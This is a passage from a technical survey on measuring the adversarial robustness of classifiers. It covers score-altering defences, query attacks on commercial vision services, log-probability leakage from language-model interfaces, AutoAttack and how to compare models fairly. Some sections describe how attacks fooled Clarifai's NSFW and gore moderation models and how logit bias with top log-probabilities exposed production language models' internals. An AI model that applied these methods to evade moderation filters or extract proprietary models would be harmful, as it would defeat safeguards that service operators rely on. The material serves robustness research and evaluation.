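None of the three 2026 papers tests its defence against an attacker who has the model's parameters or one who sees only labels. For defences that keep every label, both results can be predicted from the design. An attacker with the parameters can read the logits before the defence changes them. A label-only attack receives the same labels as it would from the undefended model, so it succeeds equally often. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that random scaling does not work against label-only attacks, and Fu and colleagues write that their defence "neither helps nor harms".

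Results from Chen, Huang and colleagues allow an estimate. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network, and ran Square Attack on the same network with and without AAA. All three columns show accuracy after 2,500 queries.

| L2 budget | Square Attack, no defence | RamBo, no defence | Square Attack, AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 94.78% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 2.22% | 94.74% | 90.01% |
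| 1.5 | 0.31% | 94.10% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 69.50% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 10.38% | 63.46% |

"Adversarial Attack on Attackers" (AAA) cites results for RamBo, a label-only attack, at budgets up to 1.5 to argue that such attacks are too weak to worry about. At a budget of 2.5, however, RamBo reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 10.38%. AAA changes almost no labels, so RamBo should do about as well against the defended network, which keeps 63.46% accuracy under Square Attack. Most of AAA's apparent protection at this budget would therefore disappear if the attacker ignored the scores.

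Altering the scores does protect a model against attackers with smaller query budgets. An attacker who ignores the scores needs many more queries, over 200 times as many in the ImageNet experiment mentioned at the beginning. The defense can therefore be worthwhile for a service that charges for queries or limits them, but it does little against someone who can query without limit.

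## What deployed prediction services return

An operator can also make attacks harder by returning fewer scores, or none. Commercial services differ widely in how many they return, and researchers have attacked several of these services. The best-documented tests date from 2016 to 2018, so they don't show how today's models would fare.

The earliest tests needed only labels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trains a substitute network on inputs labelled by the remote model, then uses the substitute to craft adversarial examples against that model. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples. However, the researchers had created these models on their own accounts, and Ilyas and colleagues note that the Google model was trained on a small dataset such as MNIST. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples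 and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports a harder test, on a classifier that the company Clarifai had trained itself. The classifier mislabelled a large proportion of 100 targeted examples, but Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% succeeded as targeted attacks.

### Clarifai: scores that add up to 1

Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), also used scores to attack two Clarifai models that screen images for websites. One detects "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, and the other also recognises drugs and gore. Each query returned a confidence for every category, and the confidences added up to 1. They took the difference between the logarithms of two confidences, which equals the logit margin if the model ends in a softmax.

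They had good reason to prefer the logit margin, since their iterative query attack on a CIFAR-10 network in the laboratory succeeded on every image with the margin and on 62% with the cross-entropy. Saturation probably explains the difference.

To save queries, the attack nudged random groups of pixel values together instead of one value at a time. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which fit into 20 groups of up to 10,000. Each gradient estimate takes two queries per group, or 40 in total, so five steps take 200 queries.

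For the NSFW test, Bhagoji and colleagues chose 30 images that they considered clearly unsafe, of which the model flagged only 21. With changes limited to 16 of 256 brightness levels, the first attack settings fooled the model on 16 of the 21. Using smaller groups and more steps, they then succeeded on four of the remaining five. The published success rate is therefore 95.2% (20 of 21), with a mean of 228 queries per success. On the second model, an image of a drug and a syringe went from "drug" with a confidence of 1.0 to "safe" with 0.67 after 197 queries. Other published examples took between 110 and 1,600 queries.

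The 95.2% is a fair measure of what the attack achieved, since a real attacker would also retune after a failure. The 76.2% (16 of 21) is a more accurate success rate for a fixed method, though with so few images the true rate could be from about 53% to 92%.

Bhagoji and colleagues also don't report how often random noise fools Clarifai, so it is unclear how many of the 20 successes depended on the scores. Twenty groups give a very rough gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01 to the true one, and random noise alone fools some networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, noise with half this budget succeeded on 19.4% of images.

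### Google Cloud Vision: a partial list of scores

When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, it returned at most ten labels out of several thousand. The number varied from image to image, and Google had not published the full list of labels. Each label came with a score that seemed to be neither a probability nor a logit. For the image that their attack produced, the service returned nine labels, from "dog" at 91% to "glacial landform" at 50%, with scores that added up to 634%.

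A softmax cannot produce such scores, so the difference between two of their logarithms is not a logit margin. A margin over the runner-up would make little sense anyway, because the runner-up was "dog like mammal", whose score rises and falls with that of "dog". The attack therefore uses only the target label's score, which has to rise as the model's prediction moves towards the target but doesn't have to be a probability.

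A second difficulty is that a label outside the list has no score to raise. The original photograph showed skiers, and "dog" was not among its labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of a dog and alternated between two operations:

1. Pull every pixel closer to the photograph of the skiers, but only as far as "dog" stays on the returned list.
2. Adjust the pixels to raise the score for "dog", with NES supplying the gradient estimate.

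The altered image still looks like the skiers, but the service labelled it a dog. Every pixel was within 0.1 of the original on a scale of 0 to 1, twice the limit used in the paper's laboratory tests. The paper shows only this one image from the attack on the service and does not report how many queries it took. The laboratory test on 1,000 images, in which the attack saw only the top class and its probability, is better evidence for the algorithm itself.

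The skiing labels no longer appeared among the nine returned, but "snow" was still there at 84%, along with "winter" and "ice". When a service returns many labels, a tester has to decide whether an attack succeeds by putting "dog" at the top or only by removing every label that describes the original scene.

### When only a label comes back

Some services give no scores, and Ilyas and colleagues' example was Google Photos, which added labels to users' pictures. They built a substitute score by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and recording how often the target label came back. Noise changes the label on some copies of an image near the boundary of the target's region, but not on copies of an image well inside it. The rest of the attack stays the same.

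In the laboratory tests, hiding the top score raised the median number of queries 54-fold. Almost all of that increase came from the substitute score, which took 50 queries to obtain where the real score took one, so the number of steps evidently hardly changed. At Clarifai's price at the time, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the probabilities, $119 with only the top one and $6,500 with only the label.

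Other decision-based attacks use no score. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label, usually far from the original. At each update, it combines a small random step with a move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The image thus moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The attack's final perturbations are about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but it can take hundreds of thousands of updates, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

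According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), the HopSkipJump attack samples random points around an image near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It combines steps in that direction with a binary search that reduces the perturbation. *Triangle Attack* (2021) questions whether an attack should keep returning to the boundary. Its method succeeded most often with no binary search, and each added round lowered the success rate because those queries were more useful elsewhere.

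Flat or rounded scores cannot stop these attacks. The Boundary Attack, for example, works on defensively distilled networks.

How many more queries an attacker needs without the scores also depends on the method and on how small the change to the image has to be. Bhagoji and colleagues compare an attack on Clarifai that took 192 queries with a Boundary Attack on a local network that took 1,229, about six times as many, for changes of similar size to images of similar resolution. This comparison is only an illustration because it uses two images on two different models, but the ratio is far below the factor of more than 200 in Ilyas and colleagues' laboratory tests.

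### Image services in 2026

Current documentation describes lists much like the one Ilyas and colleagues found. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for Amazon's image-labelling service, each label comes with a confidence between 0 and 100. The service returns up to 1,000 labels and, by default, leaves out those with a confidence below 55. For a picture of a tulip, the page gives "flower", "plant" and "tulip" a confidence of 99.0562 each. The labels form a hierarchy, so perhaps the broader ones inherit the score of the narrowest. If so, an attacker would measure a margin of zero between "tulip" and "plant" whatever the image.

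Customers can lower the threshold of 55, which could make an attack easier than it was on Google's service in 2018. A target label with a low score might appear on the list from the start, so the attacker would not need to begin with a picture of the target. The scores are also precise enough that, if a confidence of 99.0562 came from a sigmoid, a change of about 0.0001 in the logit would change the last digit.

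Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* specifies that each image label has a score between 0 and 1. In a sample response, five labels for a street scene score between 0.71 and 0.87 and add up to about 4.09, so the scores are not a probability distribution over the labels. For facial expressions, Google's service returns only one of five named levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud says it uses these levels to keep results stable when it upgrades a model, but they also give an attacker less information, since most small changes to an image don't change the level.

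Microsoft's *What is Image Analysis?* describes an interface that returns confidence scores for several classes of adult content and lets customers choose the threshold for flagging an image. Microsoft will retire the interface on September 25, 2028.

| Service | What comes back | Do the scores add up to 1? | What an attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai moderation, 2018 | A confidence for every category | Yes | The log-probability margin |
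| Google labels, 2018 and 2026 | Scores for a list of labels | No | The score of a listed label |
| Amazon labels, 2026 | Confidences above a threshold that the customer sets | No | The score of a listed label |
| Google facial expressions, 2026 | One of five named levels | No numbers | Whether the level has changed |
| Language models with log-probabilities, 2026 | Values for the 20 likeliest tokens | Only together with the unlisted tokens | The exact margin between two listed tokens |

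### Log-probabilities from language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the top 20 as standard. An attacker can subtract these log-probabilities directly to get a logit margin. If a company uses such a model to answer "yes" or "no" about a document, anyone who sees both tokens on the list can calculate the margin between them. The interface returns no score for a token outside the list, as with "dog" in the picture of the skiers.

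In 2024, two groups showed that these outputs also reveal something about the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) writes the model as

p = softmax( W · g(x) )

where g(x) is a list of h numbers from the last hidden layer, and the matrix W turns them into one logit for each of l tokens. A vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden layer, so the logits cannot vary independently. With three tokens and a single hidden number, for example, every possible set of logits lies on one line through three-dimensional space. In general the logits fill only an h-dimensional part of the l-dimensional space. Someone with enough complete outputs can therefore work out h by counting the independent directions among them, after allowing for the constant that the softmax discards.

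Some interfaces that showed only the top few log-probabilities also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Customers could combine the two features to recover the values of unlisted tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the problem described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* was reported to them.

Finlayson and colleagues found that some of the protections then in use were insufficient. The more effective ones restrict logit bias, which customers use for legitimate purposes, or require an expensive change to the model's architecture. They still concluded that providers need not change their practices, because customers can use the same measurements to detect when a provider has updated a model.

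*What do your logits know?* reports that simple classifiers trained on only the top 20 values could predict attributes that the query had not asked about, with better-than-chance accuracy from as few as 100 examples. This is more a privacy problem than a robustness problem. Knowing h or W also does not give an attacker the gradient with respect to the input, because that gradient depends on all the hidden layers before W as well.

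### What a field test can establish

In the laboratory, the attacker usually knows the list of classes, the input size and the kind of score. Bhagoji and colleagues successfully attacked Clarifai without knowing anything about its training data, and Ilyas and colleagues did the same to Google's service without knowing which labels it could return. Both attacks worked on a complete system, which may resize or compress an image before classifying it.

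For the same reason, field tests provide little evidence about which architectures are robust. Nobody outside the company can run a white-box attack on the same weights to find out why a query attack failed. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model has ordinary logits, since Bhagoji and colleagues' calculation would have worked equally well on the averaged output of several networks.

Researchers also cannot repeat the tests exactly. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record that a new labelling model became the default in December 2020, and that Google announced another in August 2024 that would replace the existing one after 90 days. In February 2020 the service stopped returning "man" and "woman" as labels. When Google announced a new text-recognition model in October 2021, it warned customers that the distribution of confidence scores would change. An attack tuned to the old scores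 might then fail even if the new model were no more robust.

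## Robustness comparisons across many models

Testers who download published networks can run white-box attacks on all of them and rank the results. But if they use the same attack on every network, the ranking depends partly on how well that attack suits each network's outputs. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Croce and Hein, who attacked 43 networks with three different losses and kept the rest of the attack the same.

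### Three losses on 43 networks

They used Auto-PGD, their own version of PGD, which sets its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each attack ran for 100 steps from five starting points. The table gives mean robust accuracy over all 43 networks, with ordinary PGD for comparison.

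| Loss | Auto-PGD | Best PGD with a fixed step size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | 48.53% | 50.47% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers mean accuracy by 5.5 points, while the better optimiser lowers it by at most 2 points. A few networks account for most of the 5.5-point drop. The class-centre network that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested accounts for 2 points by itself, because its accuracy was 85.58% against the cross-entropy loss and 0.49% against the DLR loss.

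The Carlini-Wagner and DLR means differ by less than a point, but the gap was much larger on one network. With the best version of PGD for each loss, that network kept 56.71% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner margin and 35.15% against the DLR loss. The Carlini-Wagner margin did not beat the DLR loss by more than 5 points on any network.

Both losses use logits, so neither missing logits nor a saturated softmax can explain the 21-point gap. The network's gradients were probably misleading, since the attack worked best with steps large enough to move a pixel across its entire permitted range. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such steps to an informed random search. An attacker who recovers the logits exactly can therefore still overestimate robustness by choosing the wrong loss.

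### How the order changes

Twenty-five of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and were tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table below shows the five that looked most robust when the attack used the cross-entropy loss. The last columns give each network's result under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and its rank among the 25 by that result.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | AutoAttack | Final rank |
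|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-centre loss, no adversarial training | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69% | 64% | 49% | 36% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 68% | 64% | 37% | 27% | 22 |
| Feature scattering | 62% | 52% | 49% | 37% | 16 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 61% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 1 |

The first-place network falls to last, and the fifth-place network is the most robust. Attacking with the Carlini-Wagner margin corrects the error for the class-centre network but still ranks adversarial interpolation and bilateral training above the most robust network. The original papers also reported higher figures for those two, 68.7% and 66.9% against 62.5%. Both are less robust than the network Mądry and colleagues trained earlier, which kept 44% accuracy.

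Most of the ranking is much more stable. On 17 of the 25 networks, the cross-entropy attack gave a robust accuracy within 5 points of AutoAttack's, and only two neighbouring pairs among these 17 change places between the two rankings. On the other eight, the cross-entropy attack overstated robust accuracy by between 8 and 86 points. Two of these use the class-centre loss, but the other six are standard wide residual networks trained in unusual ways, so a standard loss may not suit a network even when its architecture is familiar.

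A similar pattern appears in 19 published networks trained by various methods to resist attacks. Four of them looked more than 7 points too robust under a cross-entropy attack. Three properties made their robustness hard to measure:

- Some networks were overconfident or underconfident.
- Some had very large logits, as distilled networks do.
- Some had irregular input gradients, whose direction changes over short distances. Rescaling the outputs does not help with this.

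Untargeted attacks on these 19 networks also moved images towards only a few of the wrong classes. Adding noise to the outputs during the attack made it try more classes and succeed more often. Targeting each class in turn is another way to make an attack try more classes. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeting nine classes with the DLR loss lowered robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points.

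### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. FAB looks for the nearest adversarial example. It estimates the distance to the boundary with another class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the size of that gap's gradient. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the gap and its gradient equally, so neither FAB nor the DLR loss depends on the scale of the logits.

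Each of AutoAttack's four attacks did worse than the best single attack on at least one network. The largest shortfall was 89 points for the attack using cross-entropy loss, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the attack using targeted DLR loss. Across 49 networks, including six trained for L2 attacks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the network's original paper reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

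Square Attack is one of the four attacks because it needs no gradient. One of the tested networks keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network. The attack using the cross-entropy loss left 39.99% accuracy, the one using the targeted DLR loss left 32.34%, and Square Attack left 20.44%. A longer run of Square Attack, with ten restarts of 10,000 queries, left 8.0% accuracy on a sample of 500 images. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on most of the MNIST networks.

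In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part of AutoAttack adds on more recent networks. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the attack success rate as they added each attack in turn.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Plus targeted DLR | Plus FAB | Plus Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, convolutional | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
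| PreActResNet-18, convolutional | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12, attention-based | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18, masked gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

On the first three networks, FAB and Square Attack found almost nothing new, while raising the number of passes through PreActResNet-18 from 1,260 to 5,792 per image. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is not worthwhile for standard robust models. But on the network with masked gradients, Square Attack added 11 points. Someone testing a model with an unfamiliar output layer does not know in advance whether its gradients are masked, so the computation saved by leaving out Square Attack is not worth the risk of overestimating the model's robustness.

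These results also allow a small comparison of attention-based and convolutional networks, since all the attacks used logits on both. With the cross-entropy alone, XCiT-L12 looks 1.5 points less robust than PreActResNet-18. With all four attacks the gap is 0.5 points, or five images in 1,000, which is too small to support a ranking. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, XCiT-L12 is more robust, with an attack success rate of 28.5% against 34.2% for PreActResNet-18. The distance measure affects this comparison more than the loss does. The networks also differ in size and training, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of attention itself.

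### Where AutoAttack does not fit

All four attacks can run on log-probabilities as well as logits, but the targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes because its denominator uses the third- and fourth-largest scores.

Scale independence does not help with every output layer. When Bradshaw and colleagues' Gaussian-process hybrid is confident, every wrong class has almost exactly the minimum probability that robustmax allows. The second- and third-largest log-probabilities are then equal, so the DLR loss is −1 and stays at −1 when the image changes slightly. FAB would have to divide by a gradient that is almost zero. AutoAttack would depend on Square Attack to escape this flat region, so a high score for the hybrid would be weak evidence of robustness unless the tester had first removed the minimum probability.

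In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of AutoAttack, Buntender points out that the original software classifies an image as adversarial based on a single evaluation. A model that draws new random samples for each prediction can misclassify an image by chance on that evaluation and classify it correctly on the next, but AutoAttack will already have stopped searching for a better adversarial example.

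For random models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and repeated the final classification five times. With this setup, cross-entropy beat the untargeted DLR loss on all nine models they tested. They suggest this is because cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the label has changed, which makes the wrong label more likely to recur. A Bayesian network that samples new weights for each prediction is also a random model, so the loss that is most reliable on ordinary networks may not be the best choice for it.

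### Searching for the attack automatically

A tester can search for an attack that suits each model instead of running a fixed set. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this. It chooses among eight attack methods, their settings and several losses. For most of the losses, it also chooses whether to compute them from logits or probabilities.

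The tool first searches for useful changes to the network. It tries removing each layer whose output has the same dimensions as its input, and keeps the change if a standard attack becomes stronger. A softmax turns m numbers into m numbers, so the tool can find and remove a redundant one. It can also approximate the gradient of a step that has no useful derivative. An adversarial example found on the altered network counts only if it also fools the original.

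The tool then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It runs that attack, removes the images on which the attack succeeds and searches again on the rest. Three rounds produce a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. In the first attack of each sequence, the margin loss won nine times. A loss that uses only one class's score, or the difference between two such scores, won six times, and the DLR loss won five. Cross-entropy and FAB, which has its own loss, each won twice. In the 20 cases where the winning loss could have used either logits or probabilities, it used each ten times.

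Despite the even split, the two can still perform differently on a given model, but some of the choices probably hardly mattered because the best candidates often performed about equally well. The split is evidence against a rule that logits are always better, and it agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that the raw probability margin works well on adversarially trained networks.

Probabilities are the natural choice for attacking one defence, a network that rejects any input on which its confidence is low, because a successful attack has to make the network confident in a wrong class. AutoAttack left it with 77.64% robust accuracy, well above the 62.80% of the best ordinary network in the study. The tool's three attacks, one of which used the margin between probabilities, lowered the figure to 39.54%, and a sequence of eight lowered it to 26.87%. The designers' own attack, combined with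 query attacks, had left 31.6%.

Removing layers mattered most for a defence called reverse sigmoid, which distorts a model's outputs to mislead anyone trying to copy it. Yao and colleagues added this layer and JPEG compression to two networks. AutoAttack's robustness figure for one network rose from 5.15% to 15.27%, then fell to 5.24% when the tool removed both additions. The figure for the other network rose by less than 1 point with the additions. The same output layer can therefore distort two models' scores by very different amounts, so a tester cannot correct a ranking by subtracting a fixed amount.

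The tool lowered AutoAttack's figures by 3.0 to 50.8 points for ten of the defences. For five leading adversarially trained networks, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points. If AutoAttack is the only evidence, a 2-point lead between two such networks is therefore more trustworthy than a 20-point lead for a network with an unusual output.

### What the software expects

A tester can also accidentally weaken an attack by passing probabilities to software designed to take logits. This mistake caused the double softmax in the tests of Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues corrected.

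According to the documentation for version 2.3 of Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, a PyTorch model should output "logits or log-probabilities, i.e. predictions without the softmax". For Keras models, a setting specifies whether the outputs are logits or probabilities. Logits are preferred, but the default is probabilities, so a tester who leaves the setting unchanged will mislabel a Keras network that outputs logits.

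AutoAttack's source code, in a copy on Hugging Face, gets the model's outputs through a "get_logits" function and checks their range before the attacks start. According to project notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the developers added automatic checks in September 2021 to catch cases that the standard version may not suit. A range check can detect probabilities because they all lie between 0 and 1, but it cannot detect whether rounding has removed small values from log-probabilities or a minimum probability has made those values equal.

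The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another Python library, has a documented method that returns the derivative of each class output with respect to the input. If the model outputs probabilities, the difference between two of these derivatives is the slope of the probability margin, which can be much smaller than the slope of the logit margin.

Testers can check the outputs before using any of these libraries. If the values for one image add up to 1 and none is negative, they are probabilities. If their exponentials add up to 1, they are log-probabilities. Testers can also compare the outputs inside the library with those of the original model, which the Foolbox *FAQ* recommends when an example that the library reports as adversarial does not fool the model.

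### Counting failed attacks

Attacks such as Carlini-Wagner measure a distance for each image, and testers usually report the mean. Foolbox assigns an infinite distance to an image when the attack fails and a distance of zero when the model already misclassifies it. A single failure makes the mean infinite, so testers often average only the successes, which can reverse a ranking of models.

Suppose the same attack runs on two models and five images.

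| Image | Distance, model A | Distance, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | Failed |
| 5 | 1.6 | Failed |
| Mean of successes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Median, failures infinite | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Model B did better on every image, but its mean is lower because it leaves out the two hardest images. B has the higher median. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, so it would have worked for the Gaussian-process hybrid on MNIST, where 381 of 1,000 attacks failed.

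A success curve plots the share of images fooled within each distance and contains more information than either. At a distance of 1.2, the attack has fooled model A on three of five images and model B on two. At 1.6, it has fooled A on all five and B on three. Failed attacks need no special treatment because they are not counted as fooled images. A tester can also read robust accuracy at any budget from the curve and compare it with results from fixed-budget attacks.

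Neither the median nor the curve can show why an attack failed. If a better attack fooled model B on images 4 and 5 at distances of 0.6 and 0.7, B's median would fall to 0.9 and A would lead. A tester can check whether failures could change the ranking by calculating the median twice, first counting them as infinite distances and then as zero. Here B's median lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and A's 1.2 falls inside that range, so the ranking is undecided. Even if A's median had fallen outside the range, the ranking would still depend on the successful attacks having come close to the nearest adversarial example on both models.

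### A fair comparison

Comparisons of many models usually specify one attack for all of them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), for example, defines the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier's logits and fixes settings in advance, such as a limit of 100 steps for an attack called DeepFool. Identical settings look fair, but they favour whichever model the attack suits least. A fairer comparison gives each model an attack of its own and holds the effort constant:

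1. Fit a loss to each model's output layer. Run one common loss on all the models as well, to show how much the fitted losses changed the results.
2. Try the same number of losses, step sizes and restarts on each model, with the same computing time per image. The automated search is one way to do this without relying on a tester's skill.
3. Check the gradient before trusting a failed attack.
4. Run a query attack such as Square Attack on every model, and add a label-only attack if the scores are saturated or rounded.
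5. Transfer adversarial examples from at least one other model, at the same budget, to find any that the direct attack missed.
6. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it, and report success curves or medians that include the failures.

For the third step, the tester can count how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero, both at the original image and during the attack. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial on defensive distillation, tracks the size of the gradient during PGD and uses a loss based on the difference between logits. The tester can also move the image a short way in a random direction and compare the change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. If the loss changes but the gradient is zero, the gradient calculation is wrong. If the gradient is zero and the loss stays the same, the output itself is flat, and the tester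 needs a different loss or larger steps.

A nonzero gradient can also be misleading. Athalye and Carlini (2018) distinguish gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. They list numerical instability as a cause of incorrect gradients, so a softmax that rounds to 1 can produce one even if nobody intended it as a defence. Random gradients need to be averaged, and counting zeros would not reveal this.

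Testers can fairly try many attacks on the test images and keep the best, although choosing a model to maximise its accuracy on those images would be cheating. Every successful attack produces a real adversarial example, however the tester found it. Comparisons become biased when testers try harder to attack one model than another, which is a risk when designers test their own model against older ones.

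Attacking every model with equal effort can still be unfair if one model takes more computation to attack. Yao and colleagues searched for the best attack on an adversarially trained version of the network that keeps only its largest activations, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When each attack could use one second per image, the attack they found left the model with 63.56% accuracy. With 30 seconds, the search chose NES with a margin loss on probabilities, which left 17.70%. The tester should therefore treat equal effort as a minimum and keep attacking each model until its accuracy stops falling. If a model's accuracy is still falling when the computing time runs out, the measured value is only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

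Chance also limits how finely a test can rank models. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points. Testing two models on the same images helps, because only the images where their results differ affect the ranking. Suppose the first model withstands the attacks on 35 images where the second fails, and the second withstands them on 25 where the first fails. The first model leads by 1 point, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the models were equally robust.
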